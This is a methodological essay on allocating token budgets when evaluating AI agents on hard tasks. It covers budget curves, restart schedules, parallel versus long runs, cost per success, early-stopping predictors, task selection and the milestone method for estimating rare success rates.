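The largest set of budget curves for agents comes from AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five of the benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. The agent could keep submitting answers until it reached the token limit or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. With feedback, a correct answer also ended the run. Results for the other two benchmarks, which test cyber tasks, came from earlier AISI tests under similar rules, with feedback only.

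McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from raising the token limit above the usual one. Some published evaluations limit time or the number of turns instead of tokens, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached that limit. The table shows the average gain across models, measured from the upper end of the range where usual limits vary. The last column divides this gain by the increase in the limit on a logarithmic scale.

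| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
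| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the tested limit was only 1.4 times the upper end of the usual range. Per tenfold increase in the limit, the gain is close to that on FrontierMath, although this estimate is imprecise because it covers such a small increase. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly changed even though the limit rose by a factor of 625.

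This also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Some TerminalBench evaluations already allow 7.3 million tokens, which covers most of that range, and some SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 16 million, which covers all of it. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million therefore helps a lot, even though going beyond the most generous usual limits adds little.

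Results varied widely between models behind the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath average is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from more tokens was 15.5 points when agents were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they were not, so extra tokens evidently help an agent more when it knows it should keep looking.

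#### How much higher the curves could go

If the other stopping rules stay the same, a higher token limit can only change the result of runs that the limit stopped, so it can't raise the success rate by more than their share. With feedback, the limit stopped 13.2% of runs on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Almost all the other unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating an answer.

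The bound depends on the rule about repeated answers. A language model judged whether answers were equivalent. A scaffold that pushed the agent to try a new approach might have produced more successes from the same runs.

The limits clearly hid successes on the cyber tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and none completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. In AISI's earlier tests with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required twice as many additional tokens as the last.

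McFadyen and colleagues also measured each curve's slope over the last doubling of tokens to check whether it was still rising at the highest limit. They called growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. Growth exceeded this threshold for all ten models tested on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and for all six tested on TerminalBench at 10 million.

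The threshold is low for so few runs. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one success adds 0.28 percentage points, so two successes in the second half of the budget exceed the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model in each condition, one success is enough. A budget curve can't fall, so chance can only make it appear to rise. Still, when all ten models keep improving, a few lucky runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

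On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, was stuck at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't mean that an agent is weak.

### Longer human tasks need more tokens

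An evaluator has to choose a limit before knowing where the curve flattens. The time a skilled person needs for the task offers a rough guide. AISI took the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each task and compared them with human time, for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The relation was approximately a power law:

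tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI notes that this holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so agents wasting tokens on long tasks can't be the only explanation.

"The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and agents needed at least 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per human hour. That fits AISI's rule of thumb that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens. The rule's other figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week of work, are harder to reconcile with the fitted exponent. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The rule is best used for rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

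Token limits may also have affected the fit. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it, so very long tasks are included mainly when agents could solve them with few tokens. This probably makes the relation look flatter than it is, which would mean that long tasks take more tokens than the fit implies.

For individual tasks, human time is a much weaker guide to token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared token use with experts' estimates of how long the tasks in SWE-bench Verified take people. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the tasks experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. These tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, with only three of the 500 rated above four hours. AISI's tasks vary far more in length, which makes a trend easier to see.

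Even a loose relation has consequences for rare successes. A single limit for a whole benchmark cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the hardest ones, where successes are already rare. (It also lowers estimates of how long a task agents can handle.)

### Evidence that more tokens stop helping

Several studies have found that success levels off well below AISI's limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, used existing runs to simulate a range of token limits. For one model, much higher limits gave negligible gains on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. On the tasks the models could solve, most successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and the rate of new successes fell markedly after 150,000.

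Kassianik and colleagues also used Cybench and found a larger effect. The success rate of DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the cap was raised from $0.80 to $2.10 per run, but GPT-5.5 achieved most of its successes for under $0.80. The point at which the success rate levels off therefore depends on the model as well as the tasks. A dollar cap complicates this further because it gives a cheap model far more tokens than an expensive one.

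In the same study, agents did a defensive task: searching security logs to reconstruct an attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made 488 more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success on these tasks depends more on choosing the right searches than on making more of them.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* provides less direct evidence. It ran each software task four times with the same agent and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then stopped rising. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again and again. This shows that long runs often go badly, but not what a higher limit would do. Runs become long because they have not yet succeeded, so the most expensive ones include many in which the agent had already gone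 wrong. Raising the limit could still turn some of these runs into successes, and it would not undo any success that came earlier.

More tokens can also keep improving an agent's results while becoming a worse use of money. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. The agents' best solutions kept improving throughout, but eventually more slowly than if the same tokens had gone into fresh attempts.

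AISI's results and these plateaus are compatible. Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can test its work, as with an exploit or a program, and when the task is long enough to need them. AISI notes that METR's results cast doubt on continued gains for some software tasks. The only reliable way to find out whether extra tokens will help on a given task is to make some long runs and see where the successes stop.

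### Running some tasks further and weighting the results

An evaluator who makes only some runs long must decide which ones to continue. Stopping every run that looks stuck saves compute but biases the estimate. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can continue each run with a known probability and weight each continued run by the inverse of its probability.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 runs succeeded within 10 million tokens, 40 were making progress and 40 were stuck. Suppose the evaluator continues half of the promising runs and one in ten of the stuck ones, choosing at random. About 10 of the 20 continued promising runs succeed, and each counts double because it stands for two runs. None of the four continued stuck runs succeeds. The estimate is (20 + 10 × 2)/100 = 40%, which is correct. If a continued run that the evaluator had judged stuck went on to succeed, it would count as ten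 successes. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average but makes it less precise.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduces PROBE, a method based on this kind of weighting. Before an agent starts a task, PROBE predicts an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed. The bound should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. Checking a bound means running the task for that many steps, and the budget is too small to do this for every task.

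For each new task, PROBE sets a probability of running it, based on the remaining budget and how much the result would help keep the bounds accurate. If the task is selected at random with this probability, the agent works until it succeeds or reaches the bound. Otherwise, the agent doesn't run. Each observed miss (a task that needed more steps than its bound) is weighted by the inverse of this probability. For example, a miss counts as four when the probability is 25%. PROBE raises the bounds for later tasks if the weighted share of misses is above 10% and lowers them if it is below 10%.

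The weighting is valid under two conditions. First, given what the evaluator already knows about a task, the decision to run it must not depend on how long the agent would take to succeed. PROBE meets this condition by deciding at random. Second, every task must have some minimum chance of being run, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of task that the evaluator never observes.

Weights of this kind make the estimate jump whenever a rare miss turns up. PROBE reduces this by using a statistical model to predict the probability of a miss, written ρ. With a probability π of running the task, the value that goes into the update is

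- ρ, if the task doesn't run;
- ρ + (result − ρ)/π, if it does, where the result is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

The average of these values equals the true probability of a miss even if the model's predictions are poor. Good predictions make the values vary less.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE ten times on records of software agents, using 1,000 tasks each time. The budget allowed an average of 15 steps per task, and the target was for 90% of tasks to finish within their bounds.

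| Method | Tasks within the bound | Average bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original predictions, no correction | 81.7% | 80 |
| Simple weighting | 84.2% | 85 |
| Simple weighting, skipped tasks also count as misses | 97.4% | 258 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 |

PROBE came closest to the target, with an average bound of 113 steps, compared with 258 for the cautious version of simple weighting. Judging from the budget and the size of the bounds, it ran roughly one task in eight. Simple weighting should also reach the target in theory, but the software kept one of its settings within fixed limits, which cut off some of the large corrections that rare misses should have caused. Lotan and colleagues used the cautious version as their main comparison, so the gap between the two bounds partly reflects that choice.

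A more important weakness is that the test measured "time-to-success" as the number of entries in each run's log, whether or not the agent had solved the task. The software results therefore show that PROBE can predict run length from incomplete data, but not how well it predicts success. In a second test, on document retrieval, "time-to-success" was the number of relevant documents for each query. A third test did use conversations in which an agent worked until a program confirmed success.

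PROBE's guarantee also applies to the average over many tasks, with an allowance for error, and it relies on a correct grader. The bound is of little use for rare successes. If an agent would ever succeed on only 1% of its tasks, the time-to-success is infinite for the other 99%, so no finite number of steps can cover 90% of all tasks. An evaluator could still use the weighting to estimate F(t), by continuing a random share of unfinished runs and weighting each late success by the inverse of the chance that its run was continued.

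## Dividing a fixed budget among tasks, runs and run length

With 50 million tokens to spend on one task, an evaluator can pay for a single long run or for several shorter ones. If every run has a limit of t tokens, a budget of B tokens covers B/t runs. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(t))^(B/t)

where F(t) is the probability that a run succeeds within t tokens.

Suppose F(50 million) is 20%, so one long run succeeds 20% of the time. If F(10 million) is 2%, five short runs have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, so the long run is better. If F(10 million) is 10%, the five short runs have a 41% chance, about twice that of the long run. The two plans are equally good when F(10 million) is about 4.4%.

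When F(t) is small, the chance of a success is roughly B × F(t)/t, so the best limit maximizes the success probability per token. It lies where the steepest straight line from the origin touches the budget curve.

### When to start again

Computer scientists met the same choice in randomised algorithms, which take a different time on each attempt. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if one knows the distribution of these times, the fastest plan on average is to restart after the same fixed time on every attempt. With a limit of t, an attempt uses E[min(T, t)] tokens on average, where T is the time-to-success, and one success takes 1/F(t) attempts on average. This gives

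expected tokens until the first success = E[min(T, t)]/F(t)

Restarting can help if, at some point in an attempt, the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh attempt (*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons*, 2007). This often happens when the times are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few attempts take extremely long (*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, 2017). An agent's run can also reach a point from which it can never succeed, so for agents some limit on run length is always better than none.

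The right limit on run length depends on how the chance of success in the next million tokens changes during a run. While an agent is still exploring a network, that chance probably rises, and restarting would throw away useful work. Once the agent has settled on a wrong approach, the chance falls, and a new run is a better use of the remaining tokens.

Averages over many tasks are a poor guide to the best token limit for any one of them. On AISI's cyber tasks, the average success rate rises by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens. This could happen because each task's success rate rises in the same way, or because each task's success rate jumps at a different number of tokens. In the first case, if success rates are low throughout, the best limit for a task is about 2.7 times the number of tokens at which successes first appear. In the second, the best limit is just after the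 task's jump.

An evaluator who doesn't know the curve can use a schedule that Luby and colleagues devised for this situation. Its runs have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in a unit the evaluator chooses. With a unit of 5 million tokens, the first seven runs have limits of 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10 and 20 million, 60 million in total. The expected time to success is at most a logarithmic factor longer than with the best fixed limit.

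*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tried this on a language model that repeatedly revised a program for controlling a metal-rolling mill. Success meant reaching a target score. In simulations based on 52 recorded searches, the highest target took an average of 76 revisions with the best fixed limit, which was 19 revisions per search. It took 140 with a limit of 30, and 111 with the Luby schedule and a unit of five. With a unit of one, the Luby schedule needed 214, because most of the budget went to searches that ended after a single revision. So an evaluator can do without the curve, but it helps to have a rough idea of the shortest useful run. (The figure of 76 is probably too low, since the same 52 searches served both to choose the limit and to test it.)

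### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel use of a token budget on five benchmarks by replaying their long runs with lower limits. The table shows the share of tasks solved when one run had the whole budget and when ten runs each had a tenth of it. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
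|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are stateless. The agent answers a question without tools, and even a short attempt is complete. The other three are stateful, so the agent works in an environment that keeps its files and changes from one step to the next. In each new run, the agent has to read the code or set up the tools again before it can make progress, and a run given a tenth of the budget may end before then.

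Part of the large gain on the stateless benchmarks arises because the comparison matched token limits rather than tokens used. On HealthBench, nearly every run ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, so a single run left most of its budget unused. Ten runs could therefore use up to ten times as many tokens as one.

Grading errors probably add to the gain on HealthBench. The grader, a language model, made large errors that were about as often too generous as too harsh. Such errors cancel in an average, but not when a task counts as solved if any of ten runs scores well, because every extra run is another chance for a generous error. McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out over many answers therefore doesn't hold for this measure. Generous errors hardly matter on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

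On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run, although the benchmark had only 12 problems.

A long run can succeed where many short runs fail if the agent learns from testing its work. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, 15 hard programming tasks. One method generated many separate answers and kept any that passed the tests. Its success rate levelled off at 86.7%, or 13 of the 15 tasks. With the same token budget, a method that showed the model its failed tests and let it revise the program reached 100%. For the last two tasks, the chance of writing a correct program without feedback was apparently close to zero, so more attempts would have added little. Agents normally get feedback within each run, so evaluators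 should leave each run enough tokens to act on it.

Very long runs can also be a poor use of the budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that on one machine-learning task, agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The average would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to justify doubling the run time, so it was better to run more 6-hour agents and keep the best result. On a shape-packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that a few medium-length sessions worked best. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the usual chess Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of the time.

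### Cost per success

Multiplying the expected number of tokens until the first success by the price per token gives the expected cost of a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting this cost alongside the success rate. An evaluator can estimate it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes, or equivalently by dividing the average cost of a run by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges.

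| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The second challenge has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much per success. Irregular considers both practically solved because many attackers could afford these sums.

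The successful runs were cheap because they stopped at the goal, while failed runs often continued to the limit. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found a smaller difference in software repair, where the failed runs of two agents took between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps than their successful ones. If every success on Irregular's second challenge came before its run had cost $15, a $15 limit per run would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to about $350 or less.

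A limit can also be too low. AISI expected the cost per success to fall at first as the limit rises, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then to rise as more tokens go to runs that have effectively already failed. Tests by AISI and Irregular on subsets of difficult challenges both showed this pattern. The next table gives an example using an invented budget curve, with a price of $0.20 per million tokens and successes spread evenly between the limits shown.

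| Token limit per run | F(t) | Average tokens per run | Cost per success | Chance of a success with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | 9.9 million | $99 | 33% |
| 20 million | 8% | 19.4 million | $49 | 57% |
| 50 million | 20% | 45.2 million | $45 | 59% |
| 100 million | 24% | 84.2 million | $70 | 42% |
| 200 million | 25% | 159.7 million | $128 | 25% |

The success rate is highest with a limit of 200 million tokens, but each success then takes almost three times as much compute as with a limit of 50 million. Limits of 20 million and 50 million take nearly the same compute per success, so an evaluator who only wants a success need not find the exact limit that minimizes compute.

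Finding the run-length limit that minimizes compute per success is also unreliable with only a few runs. As the limit increases, the estimated compute per success drops at each point where a run succeeded and climbs until the next, so the minimum always falls right after a success. Fresh runs at the chosen limit give a less biased estimate.

Estimates can be very uncertain when successes are few. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. The 95% interval for the success probability would then run from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

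If no run succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite, but the money spent still sets a lower limit. By the rule of three, the cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent, with 95% confidence. For example, if many runs costing $10,000 in total all fail, a success probably costs at least $3,300. Irregular recommends that evaluators always report how much they spent on an unsolved task, since stopping after $2 is very weak evidence that a success is expensive.

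Prices also change quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. The cost measure is least useful where an attacker has only one chance, because a 1.7% success rate then means a 1.7% chance of success, however cheap the run is.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

When successes are rare, nearly all the money goes to failed runs, so an evaluator could save a lot by recognising them early. The danger is stopping a run that would have succeeded. If a stopping rule saves a share s of all tokens and loses a share a of successes, it multiplies the cost per success by

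(1 − s)/(1 − a)

For someone who only wants a success, the rule pays off whenever s is larger than a.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trained a predictor to recognise failing runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the predictor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, depending on the agent. That lowers the number of tokens used per success by about 10% to 16%. A rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4% of tokens, compared with the predictor's largest saving of 20.4%.

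In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied on the agents' own judgement. They recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own runs up to each successive turn and asked whether it could still finish within the budget. Stopping at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models mostly recognised failure late, still answering "feasible" more than 70% of the time on failing runs after using 60% of the budget.

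The false-abort rates in that study, 2.2% to 6.6%, are measured per check instead of per run. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, wrongly answering "impossible" at 50 of 2,234 points in runs that went on to succeed. A single wrong answer is enough to end a run, so if each of 20 checks had an independent 2.2% chance of a false alarm, 36% of otherwise successful runs would end early. False alarms probably cluster in the same few runs, which makes the real loss smaller, but the per-check rate can't show by how much.

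*Doomed from the Start* (2026) deals with this by limiting the total share of successes that its checks may lose. Its monitor reads the model's internal activations during the first rounds of a run. Certifying that the stopping rule keeps at least 98% of successes takes a minimum of 149 successful test runs, and certifying 99% takes 299. The arithmetic is the same as for ruling out a small p after a series of failures. On a task where p is 1%, however, collecting 299 successes would take about 30,000 complete runs, and by then the evaluator would no longer need a stopping rule.

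In practice, the evaluator has to use a rule developed on easier tasks, which may not work on harder ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well monitors tell successful runs from failed ones when both come from the same model on the same task. A monitor can do well on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks just by recognising the hard ones. On a task with a 1% success rate, such a monitor would stop nearly every run, including the few that would have succeeded.

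Early stopping also biases an estimate of p downward, because a stopped run that would have succeeded counts as a failure. *StopLoss* (2026) warns that a stopping rule can reduce an agent's success rate without anyone noticing, so it reports false stops alongside the savings. An evaluator who lets a random share of the flagged runs continue can correct the bias with the inverse weighting described earlier.

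### Which tasks should get more runs

Most evaluators give every task the same number of runs. This is simple, but it is rarely the most efficient way to divide the budget for a particular purpose.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs to divide between two tasks, with success probabilities of 50% and 1%. If all runs use the same amount of compute, the evaluator can estimate the average of the two probabilities most precisely by dividing the runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is each task's success probability. The first task then gets about 83 runs and the second 17, and the standard error of the average is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an equal division. But the second task has only a 16% chance of at least one success in 17 runs, compared with 39% in 50 runs and 63% in all 100.

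Choosing tasks by expected information leads to a similar result. A run with a 50% chance of success gives one bit of information, the most possible for a yes-or-no result. A run with a 1% chance gives about 0.08 bits on average, because the evaluator can predict failure and nearly always be right. An evaluator who chooses tasks this way will therefore tend to avoid those where successes are rare.

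Tasks that are good for ranking agents do not necessarily give a good estimate of an agent's average score. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks to compare ways of choosing a subset of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a random fifth of the tasks estimated the full score with a typical error of 3.3 percentage points. The error was 12.6 points when they chose the tasks whose solve rate among the other agents was closest to 50%, which are good for ranking.

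Category Partition did best most often. It groups tasks by features such as software project and length, then takes one from each group in turn. Its typical error on SWE-bench Verified was 1.8 points. For one agent it reduced the cost from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. It beat random selection on seven of the ten benchmarks but did much worse on one, made up of programming-contest problems, where its error was 13.8 points against 4.2 for random selection. Asgari and colleagues found its overall advantage statistically significant, but their test treated every agent as separate evidence. The method picks the same tasks for all agents on a benchmark, so one lucky selection improves all their results. Counting by benchmark instead gives seven wins out of ten, which is weaker evidence than the test suggests.

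The methods ranked differently when the goal was to find failures. When a language model picked the tasks it judged hardest, 53.0% of them exposed failures on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Finding rare successes is a different problem again. If an agent can occasionally solve one very hard task out of 500, a well-chosen subset of 100 may estimate the average score accurately but omit that task.

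#### Following up on tasks with no result

An evaluator can keep every task, give each one a few runs, and then spend the rest of the budget where a success seems most likely. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this idea in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* on unsafe answers from small language models, where the rare event is a failure. They collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. All five answers were safe on 4,923 prompts, but 790 of these prompts produced at least one unsafe answer in a separate set of 150 answers per prompt.

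The overall rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in the small sample (7.50%) and the large one (7.54%). Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate that rate, but about half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer did not produce one in those five.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a model on the first five answers and the wording of the prompts to predict which of the 4,923 prompts were most likely to fail. The top tenth of its ranking contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures (25.4%), compared with about 79 expected in a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. For a second tested model, Gemma 3n E4B, which failed less often, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

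About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth, so a prompt with a low rank can still fail. Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. The automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers, and one mistaken flag among 150 answers is enough to count a prompt as failing. For agents, the equivalent method would be to give more runs to unsolved tasks that resemble solved ones, but we don't yet know whether success on agent tasks is as predictable, because this hasn't been tested.

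Follow-up runs can help even without a ranking. With the earlier budget of $10,000 for AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at $10 a run, an equal division gives each task 14 runs and a 13% chance of showing a success if p is 1%. If the evaluator instead starts with five runs per task ($3,550) and 20 tasks remain unsolved, the remaining $6,450 pays for 32 more runs of each. A task with p = 1% that gets this follow-up has a 31% chance of showing a success across both stages. If the evaluator follows up only the six most promising tasks, the chance for each rises to 68%, but the other 14 get no further runs.

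#### Finding a success and measuring its rate

The best plan for finding one success is poor for estimating the success rate. On Irregular's first challenge, a success costs $224 on average, and spending about $670 gives a 95% chance of at least one. Estimating the success rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a hundred successes, which cost roughly $22,000.

The two aims also require different run lengths and stopping rules. Someone looking for a success should use the run length that uses the least compute per success, and move on to another task after the first success. Someone estimating the success rate at 50 million tokens has to fix the number of runs in advance and let at least some of them go that far, even if runs of 10 million tokens would find a success sooner.

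Follow-up runs can bias estimates for the same reason. Once most of the budget has gone to unsolved tasks, the share of all runs that succeed is lower than the agent's average success rate over the benchmark. The first five runs of each task still give an unbiased estimate of that average. But for a task that received follow-up runs, only those new runs give an unbiased estimate of p, because the evaluator selected the task for its early failures, as with Nguyen's 83 tasks.

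## Estimating a rare success from its stages

A complete run of a very hard task usually fails early, so it reveals little about the later steps. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to reach a state that it was supposed to reuse later in the task, which made it seem bad at reusing that state. To learn how an agent would do in the later steps, an evaluator can start some runs partway through.

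### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

The milestone method estimates p from such runs. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues) tested it later that year. The evaluator first divides the task into stages that each end at a milestone, with success as the last milestone. For each stage, the evaluator prepares the state an agent would be in after completing all the earlier ones, including its files and the record of its work so far. The agent then starts from that state many times, and each of these stage runs ends when the agent passes or fails the next milestone.

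If q₁ is the probability of passing the first milestone, and each later q is the probability of passing a milestone after passing all the earlier ones, then with k milestones

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

This holds exactly if every successful run passes all the milestones in the given order. The estimate also requires prepared states that resemble the ones the agent reaches by itself. The evaluator can take them from a human-written solution or save them from the agent's successful stage runs.

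Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each with probability 30%. Then p = 0.3⁴ = 0.81%. The table compares 100 complete runs with 100 stage runs, 25 for each stage.

| Stage | Complete runs expected to reach it | Stage runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 25 |

On average, fewer than three of the complete runs reach the last stage. There is a 44% chance that no complete run succeeds, which would give an estimate of zero. With 25 runs of each stage, the chance that at least one stage has no successes is about 0.05%.

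The precision of the product follows from that of its factors. If the stage estimates are independent and not too rough, their squared relative standard errors add up:

(relative standard error of the product)² ≈ sum over stages of (1 − q)/(mq)

where m is the number of runs of a stage. Each stage in the example contributes 0.7/(25 × 0.3) = 0.093. The sum is 0.373, and its square root gives a relative standard error of about 61% (65% without the approximation). For 100 complete runs it is 111%, and an evaluator would need about 330 complete runs to bring it down to 61%.

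Stage runs also use fewer tokens on average than complete runs. If the stages are equally long and every run stops at its first failure, 100 complete runs use as many tokens as 142 stage runs. The difference is larger if failed runs continue to the token limit. This comparison leaves out the work of preparing the states, which may take an expert many hours.

Splitting a task into more stages reduces the standard error, but each further split helps less. With 25 runs of each stage, the total number of tokens stays about the same, because the stages get shorter as their number grows. If p is 0.81% and the stages are equally hard, the relative standard error is 90% with two stages, 61% with four and 51% with eight, and it stays above 44% however many stages there are.

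The gain also depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread across the stages. Højmark and colleagues prove that N runs of every stage never give a larger variance than N complete runs, if the assumptions hold. But if three stages are certain to succeed and the fourth has a success probability of 0.81%, 25 runs of each stage give a relative standard error of 221%, twice that of 100 complete runs. The evaluator should then use nearly all the computing budget on the hard stage. When runs of each stage take the same amount of computing, the estimate is most precise if the number of runs per stage is proportional to √((1 − q)/q), where q is the stage's success probability. A stage with a 10% success rate therefore gets nine times as many runs as one with 90%.

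### The same idea in engineering

Engineers multiply conditional probabilities in this way to estimate how often a well-designed structure will fail. Au and Beck published the method, called subset simulation, in 2001 for buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains it with a chain of nested events, each containing the next, rarer one. For example, getting ten heads in ten coin flips requires getting nine heads in the first nine.

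For a building, the intermediate events might be that the roof moves by more than 10 centimetres, then by more than 20, and so on up to the distance that counts as failure. Subset simulation finds these thresholds as it goes:

1. Simulate the building with, say, 1,000 random sets of inputs, such as ground movements and material strengths.
2. Keep the 100 sets that moved the roof furthest, and place the first threshold just below them. The probability of exceeding it is about 10%.
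3. Make small random changes to the kept inputs to produce new ones, rejecting any change that takes the roof back below the threshold. Continue until there are again 1,000 sets.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the sets reach the failure distance.

The random changes in step 3 follow a rule (a Markov chain) designed to produce each new input as often as direct sampling would if it kept only inputs above the threshold. Each completed level multiplies the estimate by 0.1. In a test by Zuev with a true probability of one in ten billion, 9,100 simulations gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion. Direct sampling would need about a trillion simulations for a relative standard error of 10%.

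*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to prompts. It starts from ordinary prompts and moves in small steps towards those that produce more severe responses. This is harder with agents, because a small change to an early action can greatly change the rest of a run, and few tasks have a score that rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to success.

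The milestone method avoids both difficulties by using checkpoints that a person has chosen in advance. It is therefore most similar to fixed-level splitting, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes for communication networks. Fixed-level splitting stores a simulation's full state whenever it reaches a predefined level, then later restarts several simulations from that state. An evaluator who starts each stage from the agent's own saved successes does much the same.

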